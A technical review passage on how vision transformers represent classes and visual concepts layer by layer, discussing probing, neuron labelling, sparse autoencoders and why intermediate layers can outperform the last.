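Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced prediction depth, a measure close to the settling layer, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose activations are nearest to those of the image being tested and take the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer where this class matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it from that layer onward, whether or not that answer is correct. They studied two convolutional networks and a plain MLP, but no ViTs. Predictions with a low depth were more often correct, and more often stayed the same when they retrained the network on different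 data.

Baldock and colleagues identified images that tend to be classified correctly in the early layers but wrongly at the output. For the 100 most extreme cases in CIFAR-10, the vote at layer 4 was 98% accurate, while the full network was 25% accurate. Part of this contrast follows from how they chose the images. They looked for a low prediction depth when an image was in the training set and a high one when it wasn't. A low depth in training usually means that the early votes already favour the labelled class, and leaving out one image is unlikely to change the early layers much. The images show that strong reversals exist, but not how common they are.

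### Direct counts in a ViT

In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) froze a DINOv2 ViT-B and, for each of 16 datasets, trained a separate small MLP probe on the class token at each of the model's 12 layers. Their recovery rate, the share of last-layer errors that at least one earlier probe gets right, ranges from 18% on ImageNet to 76% on MNIST and STL-10 (photos in ten classes).

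Their counts also give the gains and losses between layers 11 and 12. In this table, both are percentages of all test images.

| Dataset | Classes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 21.3 | 2.7 | +18.6 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8.1 | 2.0 | +6.0 | 44% |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 100 | 11.4 | 7.5 | +3.9 | 39% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 10.5 | 6.7 | +3.8 | 43% |
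| PCAM (tissue samples) | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | +0.4 | 69% |

On ImageNet, the last layer corrects almost eight wrong predictions for each correct one it makes wrong. On PCAM, the corrections and new errors nearly cancel out, so accuracy rises only slightly even though the predictions change for about 7% of the images.

The high recovery rate on PCAM is weak evidence that earlier layers encode the correct class. With only two classes, a coin flip would be right on half of the last layer's errors, and at least one of 11 independent flips would be right on 99.95% of them. Each probe did worse than a coin flip, getting between 25% and 43% of the errors right, because the layers tend to make the same mistakes.

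Chance matters much less on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The last-layer probe misclassified 10,971 of 50,000 images. Of these, 9,007 were wrong at every layer, and the other 1,964, about 4% of all images, were right at some earlier layer. More than two-thirds of those 1,964 images (1,356) were right at layer 11, but 989 of the 1,356 had been wrong at layer 10, so most of the correct predictions lost in the last block had lasted only one layer.

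Some of these brief successes probably come from differences between the probes. Two probes trained on the same layer from different starting weights will disagree about images close to the boundary between two classes. A second probe on layer 12 would therefore correctly classify some images that the first got wrong, although the representation is the same. Measuring how often this happens would show how much of the 18% is due to differences between layers.

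Di Salvo and colleagues' analysis also suggests that many corrections are small changes near a decision boundary. Recovery rates were higher on datasets where the layers gave similar logits to the images they both misclassified ($r = -0.77$ between recovery and disagreement). They conclude that the layers provide slightly different readings of a shared signal. At least in this model, it is therefore unlikely that many early layers make a confident correct prediction that the last layer then reverses.

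### Earlier recognition of blurred images

The first-correct layer can be misleading when correct answers come and go like this. Gao and colleagues used it to study how fine-tuning on damaged images changes a ViT. They fine-tuned six versions of a ViT-B/16, three with increasing strengths of blur and three with increasing noise. They trained each version on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives the results on blurred images.

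| Model | Correct class ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Tuned on weak blur | 72.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Tuned on medium blur | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Tuned on strong blur | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

The strongest blur tuning raised accuracy by 10.4 points, but the share of images with the correct class in the top ten rose by only 5.1 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from moving the correct class into first place on images where it was already in the top ten. Tuning on blur hardly affected accuracy on noisy images, and tuning on noise had similarly little effect on blurred ones. Accuracy on undamaged images stayed about the same.

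In the class-head projection, the models started with similar probabilities for the correct class, but those fine-tuned on the most heavily damaged images tended to overtake the others in the middle to late layers. Fine-tuning also made the first correct prediction appear at an earlier layer on average, and this shift was larger for blur than for noise.

The average leaves out images that the model gets wrong at every layer, so it probably covers more images for the tuned model. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the additional images are likely to be difficult ones that the model gets right only in late layers, which would make the average later.

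A more serious gap is that Gao and colleagues don't give the share of images whose correct answer later disappears. In the invented example, the dog has the earliest first-correct layer, but the model then changes its answer five times. If fine-tuning made early predictions less stable, more of them could be right by luck, and the average first-correct layer would fall without any earlier recognition. Reporting the settling layer as well would help rule this out.

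In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) measured when predictions settle. They applied the class head to the class token of a 24-layer ViT-L/16 for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The top class usually settled first, then the second-ranked class, and so on. But they kept only images whose top class had settled by 85% of the depth, so their results can't show how many images change class in the last few layers.

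A language model with random weights showed a similar order, up to the fourth rank, so a stable top class is not enough to show that a model has recognised anything. In a residual network, a class with a large lead can stay on top simply because later updates are too small to overturn it.

### Revisions created by the class head

Even a large, consistent change in the class head's prediction from one layer to the next may not reflect a change in the class information the model has computed. The head's predictions from a middle layer can be biased in the same direction for every image, and a later block can then remove the cause of that bias.

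Suppose that the token at layer 8 contains an offset that is the same for all images and shifts the head's class scores. The model removes this offset by layer 12. The table shows each pair of scores, cat then dog, for two cat photos in two such models with different offsets.

| Photo | Evidence at both layers | Offset at layer 8 | Head at layer 8 | Head at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 4: dog | 2, 1: cat |
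| Cat that looks like a dog | 1, 2 | 3, 0 | 4, 2: cat | 1, 2: dog |

The evidence about the photo never changes in either model, even though the first seems to correct a mistake and the second seems to lose a correct answer. A probe trained at layer 8 could learn to subtract the offset, and would then give the same answer as the head at layer 12. An offset could also have produced the change from dog to cat around block 10 in the photo that Joseph read patch by patch.

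The head can also get the sign wrong. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes this kind of reading in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when the scores separate two classes perfectly, jumped by 0.862 at the first of the model's two final blocks and by another 0.006 at the second. The paper cautions against concluding that the first block makes the whole decision, because the head was trained only on the output of the final blocks. The size of the jump supports this caution. If this is the ordinary AUC, it can't have been higher than about 0.13 before the jump. The head was then ranking the classes in the wrong order far more consistently than guessing would, so the earlier layers must already have contained a signal.

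Di Salvo and colleagues avoid this problem by training new probes, and note that applying CLIP's final projection to its earlier layers can greatly reduce performance. But separately trained probes can disagree at random near class boundaries, whereas the head applies the same fixed weights at every layer. To check an apparent loss, researchers can train several probes on the layers before and after it. If most of the earlier probes are right and most of the later ones are wrong, a constant offset or a single badly fitted probe is unlikely to explain the loss.

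## Concepts other than the class label, from colours to objects

A class head scores only the classes it was trained on. An ImageNet head has a score for "Granny Smith" but none for "green" or "round", so decoding such properties requires another method.

Researchers have tried four methods of finding these concepts in intermediate layers. They label single neurons with the concepts they respond to, split activations into learned features, train probes on new labels, and turn activations into pictures. The first three methods mostly find simple visual properties in early layers and more complex ones in later layers. It is much less clear whether the later layers still contain the simple properties.

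### Naming neurons with CLIP

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four ViTs: a supervised model, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. All four have 12 blocks and tokens of 768 numbers, and differ only in training. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers that a block's MLP outputs.

The labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, also uses CLIP to decide which words fit which images. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training makes the vectors of a photo and a fitting caption similar. The method has three steps:

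1. Encode 113,305 images and 20,000 common English words with CLIP, and take the dot product of every image with every word. This estimates how well each word fits each image, without human labels.
2. Run the same images through the ViT and record how strongly each image activates each neuron.
3. For each neuron, take the images that activate it most and choose the word that fits them best.

The score of a word $c$ in the third step is

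$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \log \prod_{D} \big[1 + p(D \in B)\,(p(c \mid D) - 1)\big] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

where $B$ is the set of the neuron's top images and $p(c \mid D)$ is the fit of the word to image $D$, expressed as a probability. An image that certainly belongs to $B$ multiplies the product by $p(c \mid D)$, and one that certainly doesn't multiplies it by 1. A word therefore has to fit all of the top images to score well. The last term penalises words that fit most images anyway.

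This invented example has two top images and sets $\lambda$ to 1, so that the score is the logarithm of the last column.

| Word | Fit to image 1 | Fit to image 2 | Product | Fit to images in general | Product ÷ general fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 |
| cucumber | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| photo | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The neuron gets the label "green". "Cucumber" fits only one of the images, and "photo" fits nearly everything.

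CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a word, even when none fits well. Its developers, Oikarinen and Weng, found in a user study that 20–30% of neurons had no simple description, and proposed a minimum score of 0.16. Dorszewski and colleagues instead kept the neurons that scored above the mean of their own layer, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 in an average layer. This rule makes layers easy to compare, but it keeps the number of neurons kept nearly constant, so it can't show whether some layers have more nameable neurons than others, as the researchers acknowledge.

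### Colours give way to objects

The labelled neurons in each model's early layers had fewer than 100 different words among them, and those in the late layers had about twice as many. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted the words into categories using two chatbots and corrected the result by hand. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of every model and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects and organisms dominated the late ones.

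The models differed in some details:

| Model | Main differences from the others |
|---|---|
| Supervised | usually the most different words; many organisms in late layers |
| DINOv2 | a peak of places and activities in middle layers; a sharp rise in objects in the last layer |
| CLIP | the most objects in most layers; activities make up about 25% of labelled neurons in late layers |
| MAE | the fewest different words; textures make up almost half of labelled neurons in middle layers |

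Training probably explains some of this. Captions often describe what people are doing, so representing activities would help CLIP match images to captions. MAE has to fill in missing parts of an image, which requires information about textures.

The rise in the number of different words is harder to interpret, because English has few common words for colours. Only 45 of the 1,450 words used as labels name colours, while 449 name objects or machines. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons have the label "green". They could respond to different shades, or to green in different places, and still count as one concept.

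Another measurement supports the general trend without relying on CLIP's words. Dorszewski and colleagues scored the complexity of the five images that activated each neuron most, using ICNet, a network trained on human ratings of 9,600 images. The average complexity rose with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, fell slightly and rose again at the end.

A ResNet-50 showed a similar progression from colours to textures to objects. This order is partly built into a convolutional network, whose early neurons receive only a small part of the image, but not into a ViT. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of computation.

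They also fine-tuned the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP on photos of 200 bird species and, separately, on microscope images of eight types of blood cell. In both cases, the labels of late-layer neurons used fewer different words afterwards. After training on blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for organisms, objects and activities. Training on birds also increased the share of colour labels, but the share of organism labels rose only slightly on average. It rose sharply in CLIP's late layers and hardly at all in the other two models, which may already have been good at telling animals apart.

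Dorszewski and colleagues describe the lost words as concepts that the models forgot, but the labelling method could produce the same result without any forgetting. It uses everyday words, and its probing images come from ImageNet and a general collection of scenes, objects and textures. If a neuron had learned to detect one type of blood cell, the method would have few if any suitable images for it, and probably no suitable word.

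### What a neuron's label leaves out

A label describes only the images that activate a neuron most. If a neuron responds to both spiders and chandeliers, it gets a single word that may fit neither, or a score so low that it drops out of the analysis. Information can also be spread over many neurons, none of which has a clear meaning alone. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss concepts for this reason.

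CLIP adds its own errors. It can't reliably match an image to a word for something it represents poorly, and it scores the whole image, while an early neuron may respond to a single patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a feature in the first layer of a supervised ViT that responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the patch grid. The images that activate it may have nothing else in common, so CLIP would have trouble matching them to the right word.

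That study used people instead of CLIP to describe what the layers represent. It first trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. These keep only the $k$ largest features $z$ of a token $x$ and reconstruct the token from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers described 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, after looking at the patches and whole images that activated them most. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features in every layer easier to interpret than single neurons.

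The results mostly agree with the neuron labels. Early features respond to colours and lines, and later ones increasingly to objects and their parts. But people also found features that respond to curves at particular angles and positions, which the categories for the neuron labels don't include. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their features respond to the narrow space between two objects or to vanishing points, which a list of common words is unlikely to describe well.

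The two studies also examined different activations. CLIP-Dissect labelled the outputs of the MLPs, which are only updates to the token. A token can still contain green from block 1 at block 12, even if no neuron in block 12 responds to green. The autoencoders were applied to the residual stream, where the green would remain. Even there, low-level features became less common with depth, so colour probably makes up a smaller part of the late tokens. Colour may not have vanished, because the autoencoders leave up to 15% of the variation unexplained and the researchers examined only a sample of the features.

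### Following a concept from layer to layer

Tracing individual concepts requires matching features in one layer to features in the next. The residual replacement study did this by comparing the features' directions in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Its main example follows a photo of a Granny Smith apple through a supervised ViT-B/16, with layers numbered from 0. Features for green are the most important in layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appears at layer 6 and one for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smiths is present from layer 9 to the last layer.

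In most steps, the strongest estimated connection led to the next-layer feature with the most similar direction, as expected if the residual stream simply carried the feature forward. One exception was the step from layer 8 to layer 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears. There, a large contribution seems to come from the part of the token that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so green and round features don't fully explain how the model arrives at "Granny Smith". The analysis also keeps only the three features per layer that matter most for the class score, so it doesn't show whether green is still present after layer 5.

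Järve and colleagues followed features in the class token of a small ViT during training. They found that the layer where a feature was easiest to detect tended to move, usually towards the input. Features present after the first epoch moved from roughly layers 3–5 to layers 1–3. No more than 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch moved in the other direction. In their samples, the share of features specific to one class grew from 8% after the first epoch to 33% after the last.

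Järve and colleagues also found that the features that spread over many layers come mainly from the early layers, which fits the idea that the residual stream carries simple properties forward. On ImageNet, features in deeper layers responded to images from more classes, which seems to contradict the progression from simple properties to classes. The usual pattern, in which deeper features respond to fewer classes, returned on a version with only ten broad classes. The likely reason is that each autoencoder had 960 features, too few to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own. How specific a layer's features appear can therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder.

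In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained one model on all the layers of CLIP together instead of matching separate features afterwards. The model reconstructs each MLP's output from sparse features of the same layer and all earlier ones. The reconstruction came mostly from the MLP's own layer for patch tokens, but drew on many earlier layers for the class token.

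If features from layer 2 help to predict what the MLP in layer 9 adds to the class token, either the token still contained that information at layer 9 or the transformer had computed it again. But how much each layer is credited with also depends on the reconstruction model, because several layers may contain the same information.

In *fmxcoders*, Nicolaou (2026) studied language-model crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for many layers. On average, only one or two layers drove a feature's activation, even though the crosscoders' weights suggested that each feature was spread evenly across the layers. A shared feature is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept unless one also checks which layers drive its activation.

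### Probes for edges and depth

All these methods look for whatever concepts a layer contains, but a probe can test for one chosen property. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained two linear probes on the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 that had learned only to classify images. One predicted whether a patch contained an object boundary, and the other predicted the patch's average distance from the camera.

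The boundary labels came from 500 photos on which people had drawn outlines, and the distances came from about 1,450 indoor scenes with depth maps. Sanghavi measured boundary detection by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.34 for a random one on these test images. A depth error of 0.1 corresponds to one metre. As a control, Sanghavi fitted the same probes to a ViT with random weights.

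| Layer | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, random | Depth error, trained | Depth error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.1076 | – |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 |

The random network's lowest depth error is about 0.107, or 1.07 metres. Even random weights preserve information about a patch's position, which helps predict depth because the bottom of an indoor photo tends to be closer to the camera. The trained network's best error is 0.0875, about 18% lower. Sanghavi gives the improvement as 23%, which doesn't match these figures.

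Sanghavi's main claim is that boundaries are easiest to read at layers 5–6 and depth two or three layers later, at layer 8. But the depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8, so the curve plateaus without a clear peak at layer 8. With a small MLP as the probe, depth is best at layer 6 and boundaries at layers 6–7, so depth no longer comes later than boundaries.

The early layers give better evidence that boundaries come first. By layer 3, the boundary probe had made 96% of its total improvement over layer 0, but the depth probe had made only 20%. Most of the depth improvement came in the next block, where the depth error fell to 0.0887. This delay makes sense because a boundary often shows up as contrast between neighbouring patches, while judging distance usually requires more of the scene.

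### Lost, or harder to read

Both properties become harder to decode at the end of the network. At layer 12, the boundary probe is barely better on the trained network than on the random one. The depth probe retains about 40% of its largest advantage over the random network, with an error of 0.0992 compared with about 0.107. Some information about depth therefore remains, but the linear probe can't show whether the rest is gone.

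Sanghavi's MLP probe had a higher error than the linear probe at layer 12 (0.1261), but this doesn't show that the depth information is gone either. The MLP can approximate anything the linear probe does, so its higher error must come from fitting, probably because it had only 675 training images. Both probes also take one patch at a time as input, so they would miss depth information that attention had moved to another token.

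The class token never receives the last block's patch outputs, so classification doesn't train them to keep or discard anything. Sanghavi concludes that the last block discards geometry to classify, but the worse readings at layer 12 may be a side effect of weights trained for the class token.

Two further experiments looked at how the network stores depth. In the first, Sanghavi removed from each token the direction that the depth probe reads. The probe's error rose by 49–165%, while removing a random direction hardly changed it in most layers. Sanghavi infers that depth is concentrated in a single direction, but this result follows almost entirely from the design. The probe predicts $w \cdot h + b$ for a token $h$. If $h'$ is the token without its component along $w$, then

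$$w \cdot h' + b = b$$

and the probe gives the same answer for every patch. The new error shows only how far $b$ is from the true depths. A random direction among 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so removing it has little effect. To find out whether other directions also encode depth, one would have to train a new probe after the removal.

In the second experiment, Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different depths and copied only the component along the depth direction from one image to the other. After a copy at layer 8, the depth probe's output shifted by 76% of the original effect at layer 9 and by 18% at layer 12. A copy at layer 1 kept only 12% of its effect at layer 2. Sanghavi interprets the decline as evidence that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer.

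That is possible, but each layer's probe uses its own direction. Two directions 40 degrees apart would reduce the effect to about 77% even if the next block left the copied component unchanged. The experiment suggests that a depth probe from layer 8 would work less well on layer 12. Comparing that probe's performance on layer 12 with that of a new one trained on many more images would help distinguish lost information from information that has only changed form.

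### Turning activations into pictures

To use a probe, someone must choose a property in advance. The pictures that Takatsuki and colleagues generate from activations can show several properties at once, including some that nobody thought to test for. They use the CLIP encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, which also includes a diffusion model that generates pictures by gradually removing noise and can turn the encoder's output back into a picture.

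An earlier method, the Diffusion Lens, gives the diffusion model the residual stream of a middle layer as if it were the final output. This is the same idea as the class-head projection, with a picture in place of class scores. It worked fairly well on the stream in late layers, but for single attention heads, many of the pictures looked alike and had little to do with the input.

Their Diffusion Steering Lens is designed for single heads. It runs the encoder on the image and on random noise, and then exaggerates the difference between the head's two outputs, $x$ for the image and $x^*$ for the noise:

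$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 100. They put $x_{\text{new}}$ into the noise run and kept the outputs of all later heads and MLPs fixed at their values for noise, so the final picture showed only the head's direct contribution. With this method, some heads before the last few layers also gave pictures that resembled the input.

Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures by disabling heads. Disabling a head tended to change the encoder's output more if its picture looked more like the input, although disabling some of these heads had little effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. This relationship was weaker with the Diffusion Lens.

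In the other test, they pasted an object such as a flower onto ordinary photos. A vision-language model picked out the heads whose pictures clearly showed the object. Disabling those heads one after another moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photo. This worked better than disabling the same number of other heads in each layer, and almost as well as choosing heads directly by their effect on the output.

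These tests support using the method to find heads that contribute a large, recognisable object. They don't show that the colour or shape of an object in a picture is accurate, because the diffusion model can add details and multiplying the difference by 100 may change what the activation represents. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They used only eight ImageNet photos.

The pictures are also least useful in the early layers, where the other methods find colours and edges. Pictures generated from the residual stream don't resemble the input until about layer 30 of 48, perhaps because the earlier layers don't yet represent a recognisable object. But the diffusion model was trained only on the encoder's final output, so it may also fail when an early layer represents the object in a different form.

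## Why the last layer is not always the best one to probe

Sanghavi's probes for edges and depth became less accurate in the last layers of a classifier, and probes for object classes sometimes lose accuracy there too. The two main explanations are distribution shift, where the probe's images differ from the pretraining images, and the training objective, which may adapt the last layers to a task that differs from the probe's.

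An older explanation is that the best layer depends on the training objective. Chen and colleagues (2020) trained iGPT, a transformer that predicts the pixels of an image one after another, and found that linear probes were most accurate around the middle of the network. Its last layers presumably encode mostly the next pixel, which reveals little about what the whole image shows. Skean and colleagues (2025) compared several vision models on ImageNet and found that accuracy rose towards the last layer in all of them except AIM, the only one that predicts an image piece by piece. They attributed the advantage of middle layers to this kind of training.

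### One ViT before and after fine-tuning

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) point out that the models in that comparison were pretrained partly on ImageNet. They therefore used 11 other datasets to probe a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Four contain ordinary photos (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flowers and pets), and two contain clip art and sketches. The other five are versions of CIFAR-10 degraded by low contrast, motion blur, snow or one of two kinds of noise.

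The probe at each layer is a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on the class token. Probes tested on damaged images were also trained on damaged images, so the shift is between the pretraining data and the probe's data, not between the probe's training and test images.

Probing accuracy stayed high through to the last layer on flowers, but on the noisy images it peaked in the middle layers and then fell. Odonnat and colleagues then fine-tuned the ViT on each dataset and probed it again. The last layer was now best on every dataset, so they concluded that distribution shift causes the late decline.

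They had no direct measure of shift, so they ranked the datasets by the ViT's accuracy after fine-tuning and treated lower accuracy as a sign of a larger shift. But noise also destroys detail, which makes an image harder for any model to classify, whatever its pretraining data. The probes also had 50,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10 and only 8,000 for each damaged version.

A bigger problem with the fine-tuning experiment is that fine-tuning both removes the shift and matches the training objective to the probe. The last layers go from distinguishing about 21,000 classes to distinguishing, for example, ten kinds of object in noisy pictures, which is exactly the probe's task. Under either explanation, the last layer should therefore become the best one to probe.

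### Eight places to probe in one block

Most studies probe only the output of each block. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight positions inside it. In the order in which a token passes through them, they are:

1. **LN1:** the incoming token after the first LayerNorm.
2. **MHA:** the output of the attention step.
3. **RC1:** the incoming token plus the attention output.
4. **LN2:** RC1 after the second LayerNorm.
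5. **FC1:** the first linear layer of the MLP, which expands LN2 from 768 numbers to 3,072.
6. **Act:** FC1 after the GELU function.
7. **FC2:** the second linear layer, which reduces Act to 768 numbers. This is the MLP's output.
8. **RC2:** RC1 plus FC2, which is the block's output and the usual place for a probe.

Vilas and colleagues used a key-value account in which Act measures how strongly each key matches the token, and FC2 adds up the corresponding value vectors.

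The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, at the best layer for each of four positions.

| Dataset | LN2 | Act | FC2 | RC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.62 | 91.64 | 95.23 | 96.62 |
| Pets | 89.51 | 83.46 | 85.80 | 89.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.20 | 85.30 | 89.98 | 92.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.97 | 69.75 | 60.92 | 69.63 |
| Low contrast | 79.05 | 80.20 | 70.85 | 77.95 |
| Motion blur | 67.75 | 71.15 | 60.90 | 67.75 |
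| Speckle noise | 59.95 | 63.35 | 58.00 | 59.80 |
| Sketches | 33.07 | 34.90 | 28.45 | 32.99 |

Act was the best of the eight positions on all seven datasets of damaged or drawn images, beating the block output by 1.0 to 3.7 points, but it was the worst on flowers, pets and CIFAR-10. Its advantage under strong shift also depends on choosing a middle layer, because its accuracy fell steeply in the last layers.

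Odonnat and colleagues recommend LN2 when the shift is weak. They describe it as the normalised output of attention, but it normalises the sum of the attention output and the incoming token. The attention output alone (MHA) usually did worse. On the four sets of ordinary photos, LN2 was at most 0.34 points better than the block output, so the choice between them hardly matters there. FC2 was the worst position on eight of the 11 datasets. (The paper's text has "10 out of 12", which doesn't match its own table.)

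They suggest that Act does well because the wider vector separates features that overlap in the residual stream. The MLP computes Act from LN2, so Act can't contain any information about the image that LN2 lacks. A linear probe on Act is in effect a small nonlinear classifier on LN2 whose first layer comes from the ViT. The higher accuracy at Act therefore shows that this nonlinear step makes the classes easier to separate.

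### A fixed recipe for fifteen models

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) extends this work but doesn't cite the earlier paper. Four of the five authors are the same. The later study uses the same eight positions and repeats the fine-tuning experiment on four of the datasets.

This study covers 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters: three supervised ViTs, four DINOv2 models, four DINOv3 models and four AIMv2 models. The AIMv2 models learned to predict image patches and text in sequence. The researchers again used logistic regression, this time on 18 datasets, after rescaling every feature to a standard mean and spread. They probed the mean of the patch tokens because AIMv2 has no class token.

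In a search of every layer and position for the highest test accuracy, Act was the best position for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, followed by LN2 with 9.3%. The block output was best for only 5.9%. The last layer was the best layer more often than any other.

This led to a fixed recipe called Act@100 (for 100% of the depth), which averages the activations inside the last block's MLP over the patches and trains the probe on the result. On average, Act@100 recovered 41.9% of the possible gain over the last block's output. Probing the block output at the best layer recovered 31.9%, and probing these MLP activations at the best layer recovered 78.1%. For these models, much of the possible gain comes from probing a different position in the block rather than an earlier layer.

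The next table shows mean accuracy over the 18 datasets for seven of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Last block's output | Act@100 | Best layer and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 61.8 | 55.2 | 65.2 |
| ViT-L | 66.0 | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| ViT-H | 60.4 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 78.0 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| DINOv3-L | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| DINOv3-7B | 83.9 | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| AIMv2-L | 79.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 |

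Act@100 lowers average accuracy for four of the 15 models, most of all for ViT-B, the type of model used in the earlier study. Across all 15 models, average accuracy rises by about 0.3 points out of a possible 2.2, or only 12%. Without ViT-B, it would be 37%. The 41.9% is an average over the 270 combinations, which evidently gives these losses less weight. Odonnat and colleagues also chose the recipe after seeing the test results. Anyone using it on a new model should first compare it with the block output on some labelled images.

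Their control for the width of Act is weak too. A probe on FC1, which is equally wide, did worse overall than one on Act, so they conclude that width alone doesn't explain the gain. But FC1 is a linear function of LN2, so in ViT-L, one of the four models in this comparison, its 4,096 numbers can vary in only 1,024 independent directions. GELU removes that limit. A better control would test whether any nonlinear expansion of the same width helps as much, by giving FC1 random weights and keeping the GELU.

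### Shift, difficulty and damaged images

In the later study, Odonnat and colleagues also tested the claim about distribution shift on more data. They defined a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error of probes on the last block's output. The possible gain from probing better positions and layers rose with this difficulty (rank correlation 0.87).

However, difficulty is a poor measure of shift. EuroSAT consists of satellite images, which differ greatly from ordinary photos, but it is the second-easiest dataset. The correlation also arises partly because the researchers measure gains in percentage points, and an easy dataset has few points left to gain. For ViT-L, the best position raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 96.5% to 98.4%, which removed more than half of the errors. On Quickdraw, a set of doodles, it raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.6%, which is about twice as many points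 but removed only 7% of the errors.

An experiment on damaged images gives better evidence. The researchers trained probes on undamaged CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with three levels of damage. As the damage increased, the possible gain over the last layer rose and the best layer moved earlier. The models, classes and labelled images stayed the same, so the training objective can't explain the change by itself.

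Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, distinguish two settings. In the few-shot setting, the classifier is trained on some labelled examples of the shifted images. In the zero-shot setting, it is trained only on unshifted images and then tested on shifted ones. The experiment that trained on undamaged CIFAR-10 is zero-shot, while the probes in the earlier study were trained on thousands of labelled damaged images. According to Odonnat and colleagues, Uselis and Oh also found that middle layers can be better in ViTs, particularly under shift.

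The amount of pretraining data provides similar evidence. Using the best layer and position removed 15.7% of errors for the supervised ViTs, which were pretrained on about 0.25 trillion image tokens, and 7.6% for DINOv3, which was pretrained on 3.9 trillion. A model pretrained on more images will encounter fewer that differ from its training data. But these families also differ in architecture, data and objective, and Odonnat and colleagues call the findings observational.

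Training doesn't shape the final patch tokens of the supervised ViTs, so the mean of those tokens is a weak baseline in this comparison, and some of the gain over it may be unrelated to shift. The weak baseline can't explain the decline in the earlier study, because that study probed the class token.

### Same photos, different tasks

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for the role of the training objective in *Perception Encoder*. They trained their largest encoder, which has 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers, to match images and videos with captions, using the same approach as CLIP. They then froze it and tested its layers on many tasks, using a decoder suited to each task instead of a linear probe.

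For detecting objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photos, the encoder's best layer was as good as DINOv2's, but its last layer was far worse. The final output still matched COCO photos to captions very well, picking the right caption for 75.4% of them. Distribution shift can't explain this difference, because both tests use the same kind of photo. The encoder was trained to match images with captions, and its output suits that task. Bolya and colleagues found that the decline from the best layer to the last was generally smaller for tasks closer to pretraining. They call this an alignment problem, meaning that the model learns general features but doesn't output them.

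DINOv2 and AIMv2 showed similar declines on some tasks. For example, AIMv2's middle layers did better than its last layer on detection and tracking, and DINOv2's did better on answering questions about images.

Bolya and colleagues also connected a language model to three layers of their encoder and fine-tuned the encoder with it. They measured captioning with CIDEr, a score that can exceed 100. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

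| Layer | Reading text and charts | Captioning | Questions about images | Questions about videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

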